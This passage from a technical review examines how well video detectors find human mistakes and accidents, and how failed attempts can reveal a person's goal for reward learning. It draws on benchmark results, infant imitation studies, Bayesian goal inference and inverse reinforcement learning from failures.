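| PREGO, Assembly101-O | True step labels | 30.7 | 94.0 |
| PREGO, Epic-tent-O | Video | 8.6 | 20.0 |
| PREGO, Epic-tent-O | True step labels | 10.7 | 86.7 |

On Assembly101-O, more than two-thirds of PREGO's alarms were false even with the true labels, so most of the false alarms come from predicting a single next step when several would be acceptable. A baseline that used a language model to judge whether one step could follow another reached 78.2% precision with true labels but found only 20.0% of the mistakes.

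Epic-tent-O consists of videos of people putting up a tent outdoors, a task that allows more variation. Every original recording contains mistakes, so the researchers could not train only on correct ones. They trained on the 14 videos from the participants who felt most confident, assuming these contained fewer errors.

The tests are also easier than continuous monitoring in one respect, because Flaborea and colleagues cut each faulty video at its first mistake that counts. PREGO therefore does not have to follow what happens afterwards, including any attempt to fix the mistake.

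Seminara and colleagues report that learned task graphs improved on earlier methods by 19.8% on Assembly101-O and 7.5% on Epic-tent-O. The later *Task Graph Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Procedural Activity Understanding in Egocentric Videos* (2025) reports gains of 19.8% and 6.4% on the same tests. These results support checking each step's preconditions instead of expecting one particular sequence, although the graphs still do not address steps that are performed poorly.

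### How well detectors find errors of execution

For EgoPER, Lee and colleagues used AUC, which is roughly the chance that a detector ranks a random erroneous frame as more suspicious than a random correct one. EgoPED scored 62.0%, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, while the best general anomaly detector scored 59.9%. EgoPED's lead was larger on whole steps, where its accuracy was 57.0% against 43.0% for the strongest competitor. These scores combine unnecessary steps, changed tools or ingredients, slips and corrections, so they do not show how well EgoPED finds spills or drops.

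EgoPED found 56.7% of the omitted steps. It also reported omissions that had not happened, because it sometimes failed to recognise a step the person had done. Giving it the true task graph barely helped, which suggests the main difficulty was recognising the steps.

The results were weaker on HoloAssist, where most errors are fumbles such as failing to insert a battery. With verbs as the step labels, EgoPED reached 68.0% accuracy on whole steps but an AUC of only 47.3%, slightly below chance. The two measures can differ because accuracy also counts the correct steps a detector recognises, and these are far more common than mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested four baselines of their own on a tenth of the data, and all four had lower precision on mistakes than random guessing, which scored 15.0%.

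CaptainCook4D includes errors in both the order and the execution of steps. One model that Peddi and colleagues trained reached an AUC of 75.7% when steps from the same recording could appear in both the training and test sets, but 62.3% when all steps from a recording stayed in the same set. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would perform on a new video.

They also tested two general video-language models without further training. Asked one question per step, TimeChat was right 65.0% of the time but found only 1.15% of the errors, because it almost always answered that the step was correct. Asking about each type of error separately raised the share of errors found to 69.7%, but only 34.4% of the errors it reported were real.

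Later research often separates the two kinds of error. *Modeling Multiple Normal Action Representations for Error Detection in Procedural Tasks* (2025) removes missing and misordered steps from its CaptainCook4D evaluation so that the scores reflect execution. Flaborea and colleagues did the opposite with the Epic-tent videos. They counted missing, repeated, misordered and corrective steps as mistakes but excluded "motor" errors and "failure", because these do not compromise the procedure. Their scores therefore leave out the errors that most resemble accidents.

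Newer systems use more information about the task. *PROVIA* (2026) tracks the state of the procedure as the video plays. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) tests whether video-language models can answer questions about errors in 31 kinds of activity, whereas EgoPER covers five recipes. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) gives the detector the written instructions and aims to identify which one the person was trying to follow when they made a mistake. It also splits EgoPER differently so that the training data includes errors. In late 2024, *TI-PREGO* had concluded that no existing technique could reliably detect unforeseen mistakes as they happened.

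### Why someone might depart from the recipe

Suppose a detector correctly reports that a cook left out the honey. She may have forgotten it, which would be a lapse, or planned to use syrup without realising the bottle was empty, which would be a planning mistake. She may also have skipped it because she was in a hurry or because she dislikes honey. Judged against the recipe, all of these are the same procedural error.

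These explanations have different consequences for a reward learner. If the cook forgot the honey, the finished bowl is not quite what she wanted. But if she left it out because she dislikes it, a learner that corrected the omission would teach a robot to add an ingredient she doesn't want. Detecting every departure from the recipe would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

Identifying the instruction a person was trying to follow when they made a mistake would partly show what they intended. If the cook pours water beside the bowl, a system with the recipe could infer that she was trying to add water to the oats. But this inference relies on the assumption that she is following the recipe, and the system chooses from goals that somebody has already written down. This approach is less useful for videos of people doing unfamiliar things for unknown reasons.

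The person's next action can be more informative. Someone who removes the toy's cabin, fits the interior and puts the cabin back shows that they did not want the earlier arrangement. HoloAssist's annotators recorded whether the person or the instructor corrected each mistake, but Wang and colleagues combined these groups for their detection test. The distinction is useful because a self-correction is direct evidence of the person's aim, while an instructor's correction may reflect the instructor's knowledge of the task. A missing correction is weaker evidence, since the person may not have noticed the error.

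Corrections are also hard to detect from video. The Assembly101 baseline found 84.9% of them when it had the true step labels, but only 29.6% when it relied on the images. EgoPER treats correction as a type of error, because a corrective action such as picking up a new tortilla is not part of the recipe. A reward learner that discarded every frame with an error label would therefore lose some of the clearest evidence of what the cook was trying to make.

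## How reliable are these detectors?

A robot that learns from video could first use a detector to remove accidents from the footage. How well this works depends on how many accidents the detector misses and how many ordinary actions it wrongly flags. Scores on Oops! are a poor guide to either, because nearly every test clip contains an accident and rules that ignore the video score fairly well.

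### Rules that ignore the video

Epstein and colleagues tested a rule that always predicts the most common onset time in the training set, near the middle of the clip. Its prediction was within one second of an annotator's mark in 53.1% of clips. A network trained from scratch scored 47.8%, and a classifier that measured only the amount of motion scored 50.7%. Two of the three self-supervised networks also did worse than the rule.

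Zatsarynna and colleagues list the score of the network trained from scratch among the results for frozen networks, so only its final classifier seems to have learned from the onset labels, while the layers below kept their random starting weights. The score is therefore not evidence that full training fails, though it does show that a detector can reach about 50% on this test without recognising an accident.

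The rule works because failures tend to start at similar points in the clips. In their paper on probability curves, Xu and colleagues report that about 40% of clips go wrong in the middle part of the video. Editors probably cause some of this clustering by leaving a little footage before and after each accident. Removing clips that fail at the very start or end adds to it.

The choice of baseline changes how good a detector looks. The fine-tuned 2020 network (75.9%) closes about four-fifths of the gap between random guessing (25.9%) and human agreement (88.0%), but only about two-thirds of the gap between the middle rule and human agreement. The quarter-second limit is more informative because the middle rule drops to 21.0% there, while the network still scores 46.7%.

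A detector that relies on failures happening near the middle of a clip would lose that advantage on footage from a kitchen camera that runs all day. The basic detector sees only one second at a time, so it cannot directly guess the middle. Detectors that process the whole clip could learn to do something close to that, which may partly explain their higher scores.

For classification, Epstein and colleagues give chance as 33.3% because there are three classes, but the classes differ greatly in size. In the sample that Duka and colleagues counted, labelling every window "unintentional" would give 47.0% accuracy, which is close to the 48.2% that the frozen network without pretraining scored.

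A rule based on position could do much better. It would label every window centred in the first half of a clip "intentional" and the rest "unintentional". In the 8-second tray clip, where the man trips at 5.1 seconds, it would classify 22 of the 29 windows correctly, or 76%. That is one invented clip, but more than half of the real onsets lie within a second of the usual point, so the rule would probably do well on many real clips too. Epstein and colleagues did not report a position rule for classification. This makes it hard to tell how much of the later progress on this task comes from recognising accidents.

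### Which windows the detector confuses

An overall score does not distinguish missed accidents from false alarms. A confusion matrix does, by showing how the detector classified the windows of each true class. This is the matrix for the fine-tuned Kinetics network from 2020, in per cent:

| True class | Classified as intentional | Classified as transitional | Classified as unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|
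| Intentional | 62.2 | 10.2 | 27.6 |
| Transitional | 22.9 | 43.9 | 33.2 |
| Unintentional | 23.3 | 9.3 | 67.4 |

A filter that discards every window the network classifies as unintentional would catch 67.4% of the unintentional windows and wrongly discard 27.6% of the intentional ones. Also discarding the windows classified as transitional would raise these figures to 76.7% and 37.8%.

The network is least accurate on the onset, recognising fewer than half of the transitional windows. The frozen playback-speed network does about as well on them (43.5%) but makes many more false alarms. It classifies only 43.0% of intentional windows correctly, labelling 37.4% as unintentional and 19.5% as transitional.

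These rates apply to one-second windows, while a filter for training data may have to accept or reject whole clips. If it rejected a clip whenever any window looked unintentional, an 8-second clip of ordinary action would have at least eight chances of being wrongly rejected. If errors were independent and occurred in 27.6% of windows, the filter would reject 92% of such clips. Errors in neighbouring windows tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but probably still well above 27.6%. Requiring several suspicious windows in a row would reduce false alarms but miss brief accidents.

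### Accidents that are hard to recognise

Epstein and colleagues also compared scores across the nine causes of failure they identified in 270 clips. Their models did worst when the environment caused the accident, as when someone slips on ice, or when something intervened unexpectedly, such as a swooping bird. The models also did relatively poorly when the person could not see well or did not know something, such as that fire is hot. Accidents in scenes with several people were easier for the models, probably because interactions between people are more visible.

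This ranking is tentative because there are only 30 clips per cause on average. A score of 50% on 30 clips has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

However, the difficult causes are common in homes. Someone carrying a loaded tray often cannot see the floor, and a wet kitchen tile can be as slippery as ice. Lack of knowledge is a different problem because it often leads to a planning mistake. Someone who puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove moves smoothly and does what they planned, so nothing looks wrong until the bowl melts. Epstein and colleagues suggest that estimating where people are looking could help with limited visibility. It would help less with lack of knowledge, because a person can look straight at the stove and still not know that it is hot.

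Detectors can also find an accident but mark the wrong part of it. Xu and colleagues compared their probability-curve model with the fine-tuned 2020 network on four clips, including one of a person crossing a single-plank bridge. The older network marked the fall instead of the slip that caused it. They concluded that the network had learned to recognise the result of an accident rather than its beginning.

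Their own model marked the correct moment in all four clips but made similar errors in others, such as missing the start of a slip in a clip of someone walking along a road. They suggest that it still responds to visible changes against a simple background and that cluttered scenes cause errors. They chose these examples to illustrate successes and failures, so it is unclear how often either model makes this error.

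The usual scoring rule can also hide whether a detector has found the cause of an accident or only the fall. Annotators sometimes disagree about which of the two marks the beginning of the accident. In a clip of a man doing push-ups, one annotator marked the moment he started getting up, another the moment he pushed down and a third the moment he fell. A prediction counts as correct if it is close enough to any of these marks, so a detector that always marks the fall gets full credit for this clip.

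In the tray clip, the man's foot catches at 5.1 seconds and the dishes leave the tray at 5.8. A detector that marks the second moment is only 0.7 seconds late. But if a reward learner keeps everything before the mark and treats the last frame as the goal, the goal becomes a man pitching forwards with a tilted tray. Cutting the clip a second earlier would fix this, but it would not help if he had set the dishes on a weak table that collapsed a minute later.

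### Filtering 10,000 clips

Even a detector that catches most accidents may be a poor filter if accidents are rare. Let e be the base rate (the share of clips that contain an accident), h the hit rate (the share of accidents the detector catches) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of sound clips it wrongly flags). After filtering, the share of accident clips still in the collection is e(1 − h), and the share of sound clips still there is (1 − e)(1 − f). Accidents therefore make up this fraction of what is left:

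accidents left = e(1 − h) / [ e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f) ]

Suppose that a collection has 10,000 clips and that 2% of them, or 200, contain accidents. The 2% is an assumption. If the 2020 network's rates for windows also applied to whole clips, h would be 0.674 and f would be 0.276, with these results:

| | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 200 accident clips | 135 | 65 |
| 9,800 sound clips | 2,705 | 7,095 |

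Only 135 of the 2,840 alarms, or about 5%, would be correct. Accidents would fall from 2% of the collection to 0.9%, but the learner would lose more than a quarter of its good data. The filter would still do better than discarding clips at random, which would leave the share at about 2%.

The base rate has a large effect on how many alarms are correct:

| Accidents before filtering | Alarms that are correct | Accidents after filtering |
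|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 37.9% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 70.9% | 31.0% |

In a collection of difficult skateboard tricks, where half the attempts might fail, most of the detector's alarms would be correct, but nearly a third of the clips left after filtering would show accidents. In a collection of routine housework, the filter would remove about 20 good clips for every accident it removed. For half its alarms to be correct when 2% of clips show accidents, the detector would need to keep the same hit rate and cut its false-alarm rate to about 1.4%, a twentieth of the measured rate.

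The false alarms are also unlikely to be random. A detector that associates sudden movement with accidents will probably reject more clips of people throwing, jumping or chopping than of people folding towels. The remaining clips could therefore contain fewer accidents but misrepresent what people do.

Later detectors classify windows more accurately than the 2020 network, but their reported results give overall accuracy, not separate hit and false-alarm rates, so the same calculation cannot be repeated exactly. As a rough estimate, if the 76.9% accuracy of Duka and colleagues' best model applied equally to all three classes, a filter that rejected everything the model did not classify as intentional would catch at least 154 of the 200 accidents and discard about 2,264 clips without accidents. Accidents would make up at most 0.6% of the remaining clips, but only about one alarm in 16 would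 be correct. Duka and colleagues note that their model recognises unintentional windows better than other windows, so its real hit rate may be higher and its false alarms more common than this estimate assumes.

### Tests on ordinary video

All these rates come from fail videos. Even the "intentional" windows show people shortly before an accident, often while attempting something risky. Someone washing a cup may be easier to classify than a skater approaching a ramp, or harder because the training clips contained so little washing up. The false-alarm rate on ordinary footage could therefore be well below or well above 27.6%.

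No one appears to have published a false-alarm rate for the detectors trained on Oops!. The rate can't be measured on W-Oops either, because Chakravarthy and colleagues removed videos without an unintentional action when they built that dataset. Zatsarynna and colleagues leave performance on more general videos to future research. They do report that features learned from fail videos help to detect anomalies in another collection, LAD2000, but this does not show how often a detector would raise false alarms in a kitchen.

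A partial test of false alarms would be fairly easy. Xu and colleagues used their 3,004 videos of apparent successes only for training. Other researchers could take a detector that wasn't trained on these videos, run it on all of them, and measure its false-alarm rate to within about 2 percentage points. The result would apply mainly to sports and stunts, and a few videos might contain unnoticed mishaps, but it would show whether the detector can distinguish a successful handstand from a failed one or merely associates handstands with falling.

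Tests across several datasets of accidents would also be useful, but in 2022 Xu and colleagues knew of no dataset of unintentional action besides Oops!. Xu, Rao and colleagues (2025) have since made transfer an explicit aim in *Transferable Unintentional Action Localization With Language-Guided Intention Translation*. Successful transfer would not by itself establish a low false-alarm rate, because a detector could work well on a new collection of accidents and still flag ordinary actions.

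Related detectors, which look for unusual events in footage from fixed surveillance cameras, can fail on footage from outside their training dataset. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested this across four datasets, using four existing networks to extract features from the frames. Average AUC, for which guessing gives 50%, was 70.4% when training and test footage came from the same dataset but 49.9% when they came from different ones. The network with the highest AUC within a dataset had the largest drop across datasets. Replacing the method that turned features into anomaly scores still left a drop of about 20 points, which suggests that the problem lay in the features.

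This may be partly because what counts as "unusual" depends on the place. In one of the datasets, the anomalies are bikes and carts on a pedestrian walkway, which would be normal on a road. These detectors learn only from normal footage, so they can flag a new scene as abnormal even when nothing has happened. The audit also found the number of false alarms per hour prohibitive, even at a favourable setting.

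Detectors that learn from labelled anomalies have also transferred poorly between datasets. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 56.1% for a method trained on ShanghaiTech, a set of campus videos, and tested on UCF-Crime, and 55.9% in the other direction. The method beat every competitor in the comparison, and the paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

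This evidence is indirect because it comes from surveillance footage, where many anomalies, such as fights and thefts, are intentional. Unintentional actions may also vary less between settings, since a fall looks much the same on a campus as in a kitchen. Oops! covers hundreds of scenes, so a detector trained on it may transfer better than one trained on footage from a few fixed cameras. Still, the surveillance results show that a detector can score reasonably well on one dataset and fail on another.

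### Whether the confidence scores mean anything

A filter could limit false alarms by acting only when the detector is confident. For this to work predictably, the detector must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the windows it rates as 80% likely to be unintentional should be unintentional. We know of no published calibration test for the Oops! detectors.

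There are reasons to expect these detectors to be poorly calibrated. Zatsarynna and colleagues balanced the three classes during training, and Duka and colleagues gave errors on rarer classes more weight. Both choices help a network learn about transitions, but they also bias it toward predicting transitions more often than they occur, even in fail videos. Xu and colleagues trained their model to output a probability curve from a spread of possible onsets. That spread reflects disagreement among annotators, so the curve may not measure the model's uncertainty, and the localization test uses only the curve's highest point.

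A change in the base rate would upset even a well-calibrated detector. Suppose that a detector is calibrated on a collection in which half the clips contain accidents, and that it gives a new clip an 80% probability of containing one. Those are odds of 4 to 1. If the clip came from a collection with a 2% base rate, the odds would have to change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds) = 4 × (2/98) / (50/50) ≈ 0.08

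Odds of 0.08 to 1 are a probability of about 7.5%, so a clip that looked like a clear accident in the first collection would probably be a false alarm in the second.

This correction requires a good estimate of the new base rate. It also assumes that accidents and ordinary actions each get the same range of scores in both collections, which the surveillance results give reason to doubt. Checking would require labelling a sample of the videos the robot will learn from. At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 of those clips would contain only about 20 accidents, enough to measure the hit rate only to within about 20 percentage points either way.

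## What does a failed attempt reveal about its goal?

Once a detector has found an accident, a robot learning from the video still has to work out what the person was trying to do. The failed attempt can be good evidence. Someone who reaches for a high shelf three times and misses shows roughly where they want their hand to go. Psychologists have tested whether small children use such evidence, and computer scientists have tried several ways of getting machines to use it.

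### Children who finish what an adult could not

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects he had built for the experiment, so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled hard on both ends, and another was a loop that fitted over a prong. Ten children watched an adult complete the action with each object three times. Ten others watched the adult try and fail three times, missing in a different way each time. For example, he dropped the loop to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. He showed no sign of failure in his face or voice. Each child then had 20 seconds with the object.

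Children who had seen only failures completed 80% of the actions, and children who had seen successes completed 76%. In the two control groups, children who saw no demonstration completed 24%, and those who watched the adult handle the objects in some other way completed 20%. The children who had watched failures were also quick, taking 5.1 seconds on average compared with 4.0 for those who had watched successes, a difference that could be due to chance. Meltzoff searched the recordings for signs that the children who had watched failures were using trial and error, and found none.

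The children could have copied the misses instead. In the group that watched the adult handle the objects in other ways, nine of the ten children copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, so children of this age do imitate actions that seem pointless.

In a second experiment, sixty more children saw the attempt to pull the dumbbell apart. Half of them saw a woman's hand slip off the end, and the other half saw mechanical pincers make the same movements and slip off in the same way. Of the children who had watched the woman, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the machine.

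Meltzoff left open whether the children attributed an intention to the adult's mind or treated the action as aimed at something without thinking about minds. A reward learner needs only the second ability. Meltzoff also mentions in a footnote that the adult was acting, and actually intended to look as if he were failing. The children therefore inferred the goal he was pretending to have, not his actual one.

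### "There!" and "Woops!"

The adult in Meltzoff's experiment never signaled that anything had gone wrong. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) added such a signal in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*. Twenty children aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult perform pairs of actions on objects that then did something interesting. The adult marked some actions as intentional by saying "There!" and others as accidental by saying "Woops!". Given a turn, the children imitated almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

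This is close to what an accident detector would do for a robot, since the voice supplies a label and the learner decides what to copy, but silent video has no voice to supply the label. The children may also have learned only that "Woops!" means "don't do that". That would be enough to filter out an accident, but not to work out what the adult had wanted instead.

### Does the goal come from the person or the object?

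A toddler who finds a loop beside a prong might hang the loop on the prong simply because it can hang there. Psychologists call such a possible use an affordance. *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) tested whether affordances could explain Meltzoff's result.

They repeated his conditions and added two. In the first, a screen hid the adult's actions, so the children saw the loop on the table and then on the prong. In the second, the adult held the loop about a centimetre from the prong for 10 seconds and then put it back. The researchers also recorded what each child did first, because many children tried several things in 20 seconds. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the ten children in each group completed the action.

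| What the children saw | 1995, 18 months | 2002, 19 months | 2002, 17 months | 2002, 19 months, first action only | 2002, 17 months, first action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed action | 76 | 76 | 70 | 60 | 62 |
| Failed attempt | 80 | 54 | 44 | 32 | 24 |
| Start and finish only | – | 48 | 39 | 26 | 16 |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48 | – | 28 |
| Other handling | 20 | 25 | – | 12 | – |

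Within the 20 seconds, children who saw a failed attempt did better than those who watched other handling (54% against 25%), but not significantly better than those who saw only the start and finish or the parts held close together. What children did first after seeing a failed attempt fits Meltzoff's account least well. If they had worked out what the adult wanted, we might expect them to do it straight away, as most of those who saw the completed action did, but they usually did something else first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the children may have been exploring at first, and learned from this what the object could do.

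One reply is that the children behind the screen saw the finished result, which the failed-attempt group never did. Their success shows that the action can be learned another way, but not that the failed-attempt group learned it that way. Another is that an adult who holds a loop in front of a prong for 10 seconds may also look as if he is about to hang it up, so that condition may display a goal too. Finally, with ten children in each group, the 6-point difference between 54% and 48% has a margin of error of about 25 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of watching someone try.

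Affordances also don't easily explain the result with the mechanical pincers, which gripped and pulled the dumbbell in the same places as the woman's hands. But children may be less inclined to imitate a machine, and Meltzoff tested only one object with the pincers.

Results from older children were inconclusive. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2006), in *Preschoolers' behavioural reenactment of "failed attempts"*, repeated the screen experiment at 31 and 41 months, ages at which children show in other tests that they understand intentions. Scored by their first action, the 41-month-olds completed the task in 52% of trials after seeing a failed attempt and 58% after seeing only the start and finish. They also copied the failure itself in 34% of trials, compared with 10% for the 31-month-olds, so children who understand intentions evidently may still copy what an adult literally did.

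Evidence from younger infants is similarly mixed. *12‐Month‐Olds Produce Others' Intended but Unfulfilled Acts* (Nielsen, 2009) found that 12-month-olds produced the intended outcome as often after watching a failed attempt as after a successful one. But the objects were designed to make the possible outcome easy to identify, so the result fits both explanations. Brandone and Wellman avoided this problem by measuring how long infants looked at events instead of having them handle objects. Infants of 10 and 12 months recognised that a failed reach was aimed at something, but what someone is reaching for is usually in plain view.

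A machine that correctly identifies the goal of a failed attempt may likewise be relying on the objects rather than the movement. This often gives the right answer, because loops go on prongs and dishes go on tables. To show that the attempt itself carried information about the goal, an experimenter would need objects with two equally obvious uses and a person who tries and fails to carry out one of them.

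### Decoding goals from video features

This research on children partly inspired the transformer that Epstein and Vondrick trained on Oops! clips. They reasoned that a model trained only on successful actions cannot distinguish what people do from what they want, because the two always coincide. They trained their model on onset marks and on whether a sequence was intact, without any descriptions of goals, then tested whether its features contained information about goals.

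To do this, they froze the model and trained a single linear layer to convert its features into a subject, a verb and an object. For each position, the layer outputs a list of numbers and picks the word whose own list, taken from the language model BERT, matches best. The correct answer was the goal a worker had written down for footage before the onset of failure, and what the worker said had gone wrong for footage after it. For the tray clip, the correct answers might be "man carries dishes" before the failure and "man drops dishes" after it.

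The table shows how often the correct words ranked first and, in the last column, how often the correct triple ranked in the top five. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the features | Subject | Verb | Object | Whole triple | Whole triple in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on failures | 34.3 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 3.3 | 14.4 |
| 3D network trained on failures | 29.4 | 26.4 | 44.7 | 2.9 | 13.9 |
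| Kinetics network | 26.8 | 27.3 | 36.0 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
| Random features | 23.7 | 22.7 | 44.8 | 1.4 | 8.7 |

With thousands of words to choose from, random guessing would almost never produce a correct triple, so 3.3% is well above chance. Still, about 29 of every 30 top answers were wrong in at least one word. Some of those will have been near misses, such as "person" for "man", which count as errors here.

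The random features, which are the more useful comparison, do nearly as well as the transformer on objects (44.8% against 45.0%), probably because a few objects are so common in the answers that a layer can score well by always naming them. The transformer's features do better on the other two parts, identifying the subject correctly about 11 points more often than random features and the verb 7 points more often.

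Half the answers behind these scores describe goals and half describe accidents. Epstein and Vondrick do not report the two separately in this comparison, so a model that named falls well and goals poorly could get the same scores. They also conclude that seeing failures is crucial for learning about goals, but they did not test the same transformer trained only on successes, which that conclusion requires. The Kinetics network had seen only successes, but its design and labels also differed, and it had higher top-five accuracy on the whole triple.

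### Correcting an accident in feature space

The goal is fairly straightforward to name from the footage before an accident, because the person is still doing what they meant to do. Epstein and Vondrick also tried to recover the goal from the accident footage, with a method they call action auto-correct, by analogy with spelling correction. The method slightly changes the features of the failed part of the video until the model classifies that part as intentional. The changed features are supposed to represent how the action would have gone if it had succeeded.

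The method works on the features that the 3D network produces for each window, before they enter the transformer. It looks for new features that make this quantity small:

J = max(0, D(new) − D(old)) + 2 × (sum over windows of I(new))

Here D is the model's measure of how disjointed the whole sequence is, and I is the cross-entropy loss with "intentional" as the correct class. The first term is zero as long as the corrected video is no more disjointed than the original. The second falls as the model assigns the corrected windows a higher probability of being intentional.

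The method changes only the windows that the model already classifies as unintentional. At each step, it moves each feature by 0.03 in the direction that would reduce J. It stops when the model classifies the windows as intentional, or after 25 steps. Epstein and Vondrick also limit each feature's total change to 1, but 25 steps of 0.03 can change a feature by at most 0.75, so this limit never applies with their settings.

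The corrected features then go through the transformer and the word decoder. If the method works on the tray clip, "man drops dishes" should fall in the ranking and "man carries dishes" should rise. The table gives the change in the percentage of clips for which each description was in the top five.

| Method and features | True goal | True failure |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-correct, transformer | +1.6 | −3.3 |
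| Auto-correct, Kinetics network | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Auto-correct, 3D network trained on failures | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Straight-line extension, transformer | +0.6 | −0.5 |

The straight-line extension is a simple alternative that uses only the features from before the accident and continues them in the direction they were moving. Epstein and Vondrick report that this worked better than leaving the features unchanged or reusing those from the last moment before the accident, but not as well as auto-correct.

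Its gain was nonetheless small. The true goal entered the top five in 1.6 more clips out of every 100. The failure dropped out about twice as often, so the method is better at removing the failure from the description than at adding the goal. The average rank of the true goal also improved by 15.8 million places, which is a small change if the decoder ranked every combination of the 3,615 words in the vocabulary, because that list would have about 47 billion entries. The table gives only the changes, not how often the decoder found the goal before or after correction.

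### Why an intentional-looking clip may have the wrong goal

Auto-correct uses a procedure from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. A small change to the pixels can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon, although people still see a panda. Epstein and Vondrick describe goals as the adversarial examples of failed action. But in ordinary adversarial examples, the alteration reveals the classifier's weaknesses and very little about the class it wrongly predicts.

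J has no term for what this particular person wanted. Calmly setting the tray down on the floor or turning back to the kitchen would both be intentional. The coherence term helps somewhat, because the corrected part has to follow from the beginning of the video, but many intended actions could follow from a man walking with a tray.

The increase in the true goal's rank is evidence that the corrections carry some information about goals, and the much smaller changes with Kinetics features suggest that training on failures contributes to the increase. But the decoder learned to give goal descriptions for windows that look intentional and accident descriptions for windows that look unintentional, so correcting a window to look intentional may simply switch the decoder from accident vocabulary to goal vocabulary. Descriptions such as "man rides bike" would then rise in rank for every clip, whether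 or not riding a bike was the goal.

A control could separate these explanations by comparing how far "man carries dishes" rises after the tray clip is corrected with how far goals from other clips rise. If they all rise by about the same amount, the correction has made the clip look successful without adding information about this man. Epstein and Vondrick do not report such a test.

They do report that individual features seem to respond to intentions that recur across different scenes. They found these features by correlating each of the 512 output features with each word in the vocabulary. With more than 1.8 million pairs, some striking matches would appear by chance, so the few examples they show are suggestive at best.

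### Inferring the goal of someone who plans badly

Another approach uses an explicit model of how people choose actions to infer what they wanted from what they did. The usual version assumes that people mostly pick the best next action for their goal and occasionally pick a worse one at random. This suits slips of the hand, but people also fail because they don't think far enough ahead.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) models a person as a planner with limited resources. The simulated person searches briefly for a plan, carries out part of it, and plans again when the plan runs out. Sometimes the search stops too soon, and the person confidently follows a plan that cannot work. The researchers' program keeps several hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As it observes new actions, it extends the plans and gives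 more weight to the hypotheses that predicted those actions. It can then infer goals even when the person backtracks or fails irreversibly.

In an invented example, a woman in a kitchen wants either a mug from the middle shelf, which she can reach from the floor, or the flour from the top shelf, which she can reach only with a ladder. Based on what people usually want, an observer starts with a probability of 0.7 for the mug and 0.3 for the flour. The woman fetches a stool that is too short for the top shelf.

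A perfect planner would never do this. She would not need a stool for the mug, and for the flour she would bring the ladder. A planner who can stop thinking too soon might well fetch the stool for the flour without checking its height. Say that the probability of this is 0.3, and that the probability of her fetching the stool for no good reason when she wants the mug is 0.02. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

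P(flour | stool) = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.87

Next, she climbs up and stretches towards the top shelf. If she would do this with probability 0.9 when she wants the flour and 0.1 when she wants the mug, the probability that she wants the flour rises to 0.98.

| Goal | At the start | After she fetches the stool | After she stretches upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
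| Mug | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

She never gets the flour, and the last frame shows her standing on a stool with empty hands. Her failed plan is still strong evidence of her goal, because it makes sense for only one of the two. But if the stool is six steps away in the wrong direction, the usual model has to treat the walk as six separate random errors whichever goal she has, so the walk does not favour either.

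This approach covers the planning mistakes that accident detectors are likely to overlook, since a woman walking across a kitchen to fetch a stool shows no onset of failure. But it needs information that video does not supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give their program the possible goals, their starting probabilities, and a symbolic description of the environment, in which a stool has a known height and a shelf is either reachable or not. Someone would have to produce all of this for the kitchen in the clip, either by hand or with a vision system that makes its own errors.

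### Using failures to learn a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them, whereas the usual way of training a robot is to use a reward to find good behaviour. Most methods use only successful examples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) also uses failed ones. It argues that people who learn by trial and error produce many failures, and that failing on purpose can be easier than succeeding.

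Both kinds of method describe behaviour by its average features, such as how often the dishes end up whole on the table and how often they end up broken. The standard approach looks for behaviour that has the same average features as the successful demonstrations and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it does not assume anything the demonstrations do not support. Shiarlis and colleagues keep this requirement and add a reason to differ from the failures. In simplified notation, they maximise

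H + (sum over features of w × z) − (λ/2) × (sum over features of w²)

where H measures the randomness of the behaviour, z is the learned behaviour's average for a feature minus the average in the failed demonstrations, and w is the weight that the failures contribute to the reward for that feature. The constant λ keeps these weights small. For any given behaviour, the best choice is w = z/λ, so a feature gets a large weight if the learned behaviour and the failures differ greatly on it.

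Suppose the learned behaviour currently leaves the dishes on the table in 90% of attempts and breaks them in 10%, while the failed demonstrations break them every time. With λ at 3, the failures add 0.3 to the reward for dishes on the table (0.9 divided by 3) and subtract 0.3 from the reward for broken dishes. Carrying the tray out of the kitchen happens in every attempt, successful or not, so its z is zero and the method does not penalize it just because the man did it before he tripped.

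In experiments with simulated tasks and data from a real robot, Shiarlis and colleagues found that their method learned faster than the standard one it extends and worked better in new situations, especially when there were few successful demonstrations. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Xie, Li and Zhang, later used failures in a Bayesian version, where the failures help narrow the range of rewards that could explain the data.

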